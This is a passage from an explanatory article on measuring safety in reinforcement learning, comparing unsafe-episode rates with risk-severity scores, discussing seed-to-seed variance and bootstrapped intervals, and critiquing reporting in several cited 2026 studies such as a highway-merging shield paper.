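Severity is therefore the more precise of the two only if

q > p(1 + c²)

Tangri and Calliess proved a more general version of the formula and used it to compare training signals.

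Suppose that 1% of episodes cross the threshold, 20% pass the margin, and c is 1. After 200 episodes, the relative error is about 70% for the unsafe-episode rate and 21% for the severity. Estimating the unsafe-episode rate with the same relative error as the severity would take 2,200 episodes.

That advantage can disappear in three ways:

- **Failures are common.** If 10% of episodes cross the threshold and the other numbers stay the same, both errors are 21%.
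- **The margin is too close to the threshold.** With the margin at 9°, p and q are equal, so severity is never more precise. It is less precise whenever some unsafe episodes are worse than others.
- **A few episodes dominate the total.** Suppose 19% of episodes have a severity of 0.01° and 1% have a severity of 0.5°. Those few failures supply 72% of the total severity, c rises to about 3.1, and the error after 200 episodes rises from 21% to 51%.

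The extra precision of risk severity can help when comparing policies. Suppose a second policy crosses both thresholds twice as often as the policy with rates of 1% and 20%, with the same severities when it does. After 200 episodes each, the expected difference in unsafe-episode rates is 0.8 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance, while the expected difference in severity is 2.8 standard errors. But this comparison assumes that failures double when near misses do, which may not be true.

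A precise estimate of severity doesn't give a precise estimate of the failure rate. A small change to policy B could leave its severity almost the same and raise its unsafe-episode rate from zero to 100%. Adding the standard deviation doesn't fix this, because a bell curve fitted to the two numbers can greatly understate the failure rate, as Tangri and Calliess found with the walking robot's costs. Extreme value methods make better use of near misses, but they must assume a shape for the tail.

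### Proximity on a simulated highway

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, May 2026) tests a "shield" that checks each action of a driving policy and replaces those that would bring the car too close to others. In the highway-merging experiments, Tomashevskiy based the safety cost on the distance to the nearest vehicle because collisions are rare in short simulations, while close approaches happen often enough to show whether safety has changed.

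In the calmest merging traffic, the shielded policy had a reported collision rate of 0.05%. Estimating a rate that low with a relative error of 20% would take about 50,000 episodes.

The study nevertheless uses the collision rate as its main safety result and reports "proximity risk" as a secondary one. With the shield, the average collision rate across four driving tasks and four levels of changing traffic fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. Proximity risk in merging also fell, from between 0.88 and 1.00 to about 0.02.

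But proximity risk barely distinguished the unshielded results, because it seems to have reached its maximum. On the racetrack task, it was 1.000 at three levels of change, while the collision rate was 4.0%, 4.8% and 18.7%. A score that is always at its maximum has no sampling error, but it also can't show which condition is most dangerous. A smaller margin would probably have separated the conditions.

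The published tables also have problems that limit what readers can conclude. Many of the same "±" values appear under collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance, although these measure different things. Two minimum distances for unshielded merging, 12.31 and 19.92, are exactly 100 times the collision rates for the same conditions. The large reduction in collisions may well be real, but the minimum distances are not usable.

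### Training runs that disagree

Running more episodes makes the score of one policy more precise, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone trained the policy again. Suppose a researcher trains K policies with different seeds and runs each for N episodes. If s is the standard deviation between the policies' true mean severities and e is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy, the squared standard error of the overall mean is

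s²/K + e²/(KN)

Running more episodes per seed shrinks only the second term. With s at 0.1° and e at 0.6°, five seeds with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 0.052°. Running 1,000 episodes per seed lowers it only to 0.046°. Ten seeds with 50 episodes each give 0.041° with 500 test episodes instead of 5,000, but training five more policies may require far more resources than testing them.

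*CRAX* has the most useful data on how many seeds to train. It trains eight methods with 20 seeds on eight tasks and calculates how wide the 95% interval would have been with fewer seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed altogether.

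Three seeds can also agree by luck. On two of the tasks, the interval from the first three seeds was narrower than the one from all 20, so the early results gave no sign that the estimate was unreliable. Even repeating a run can change the outcome. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared five pairs of reruns and found that returns differed by up to 47%. In four pairs, one run had more than twice the cost of the other at some point in training.

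An average over seeds can also be within the cost limit when one of the policies exceeds it. On a walking task, OQ-SAC's worst 10% of episodes had a mean cost of 10.7 over five seeds, well below the limit of 25, but one of the five policies scored 28.3 and the other four averaged 6.3. Tetteh and Fleming therefore call a method safe on a task only if every seed meets the limit. The rule is sensible, but each score depends on just ten episodes, so a policy at 28.3 could easily be under the limit in another test.

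### What to report

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a good example of how to report results. The researchers trained each method with ten seeds, used short tests to select one version of the policy per seed, and then ran each selected policy for 1,000 episodes. They reported the share of safe episodes, the largest violation and the cumulative exceedance, with 95% intervals across seeds.

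They also reported the safety rate of the worst seed. This matters because their main average, the interquartile mean, drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If nine policies were safe in every episode and the tenth in only half, the interquartile mean would still be 100%.

A paper should show how risk severity is distributed over episodes, either with a histogram or with four numbers: the share of episodes at zero, the median, the mean of the worst 10% and the maximum. The share at zero is 1 − q, so it also helps readers judge how precise the mean severity is.

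The usual formula for a 95% interval works badly when most episodes score zero and a few score highly, so bootstrapping is a better default. A program draws N episodes at random from the N recorded episodes, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean severity. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. To judge a training method, the program should draw seeds first and then episodes within each seed, because episodes from one policy tend to resemble each other.

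Bootstrapping resamples only the observed episodes, so it can't make up for episodes that nobody ran. For policy C's ten episodes, it gives an interval of 0° to 0.6° around the mean of 0.20°, and about 35% of the resamples don't include the bad episode. For policy B, it gives an interval of zero width at 1.5°. The Wilson interval for the unsafe-episode rate is better here because it still allows for unsafe episodes that the test missed.

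Publishing the recorded angles would make most of these choices less important. A thousand full-length cart-and-pole episodes contain 500,000 angles, which fit in a file of a few megabytes. If each angle were listed with its seed and episode number, readers could change the margin or the CVaR fraction, or calculate a different measure, without training anything.
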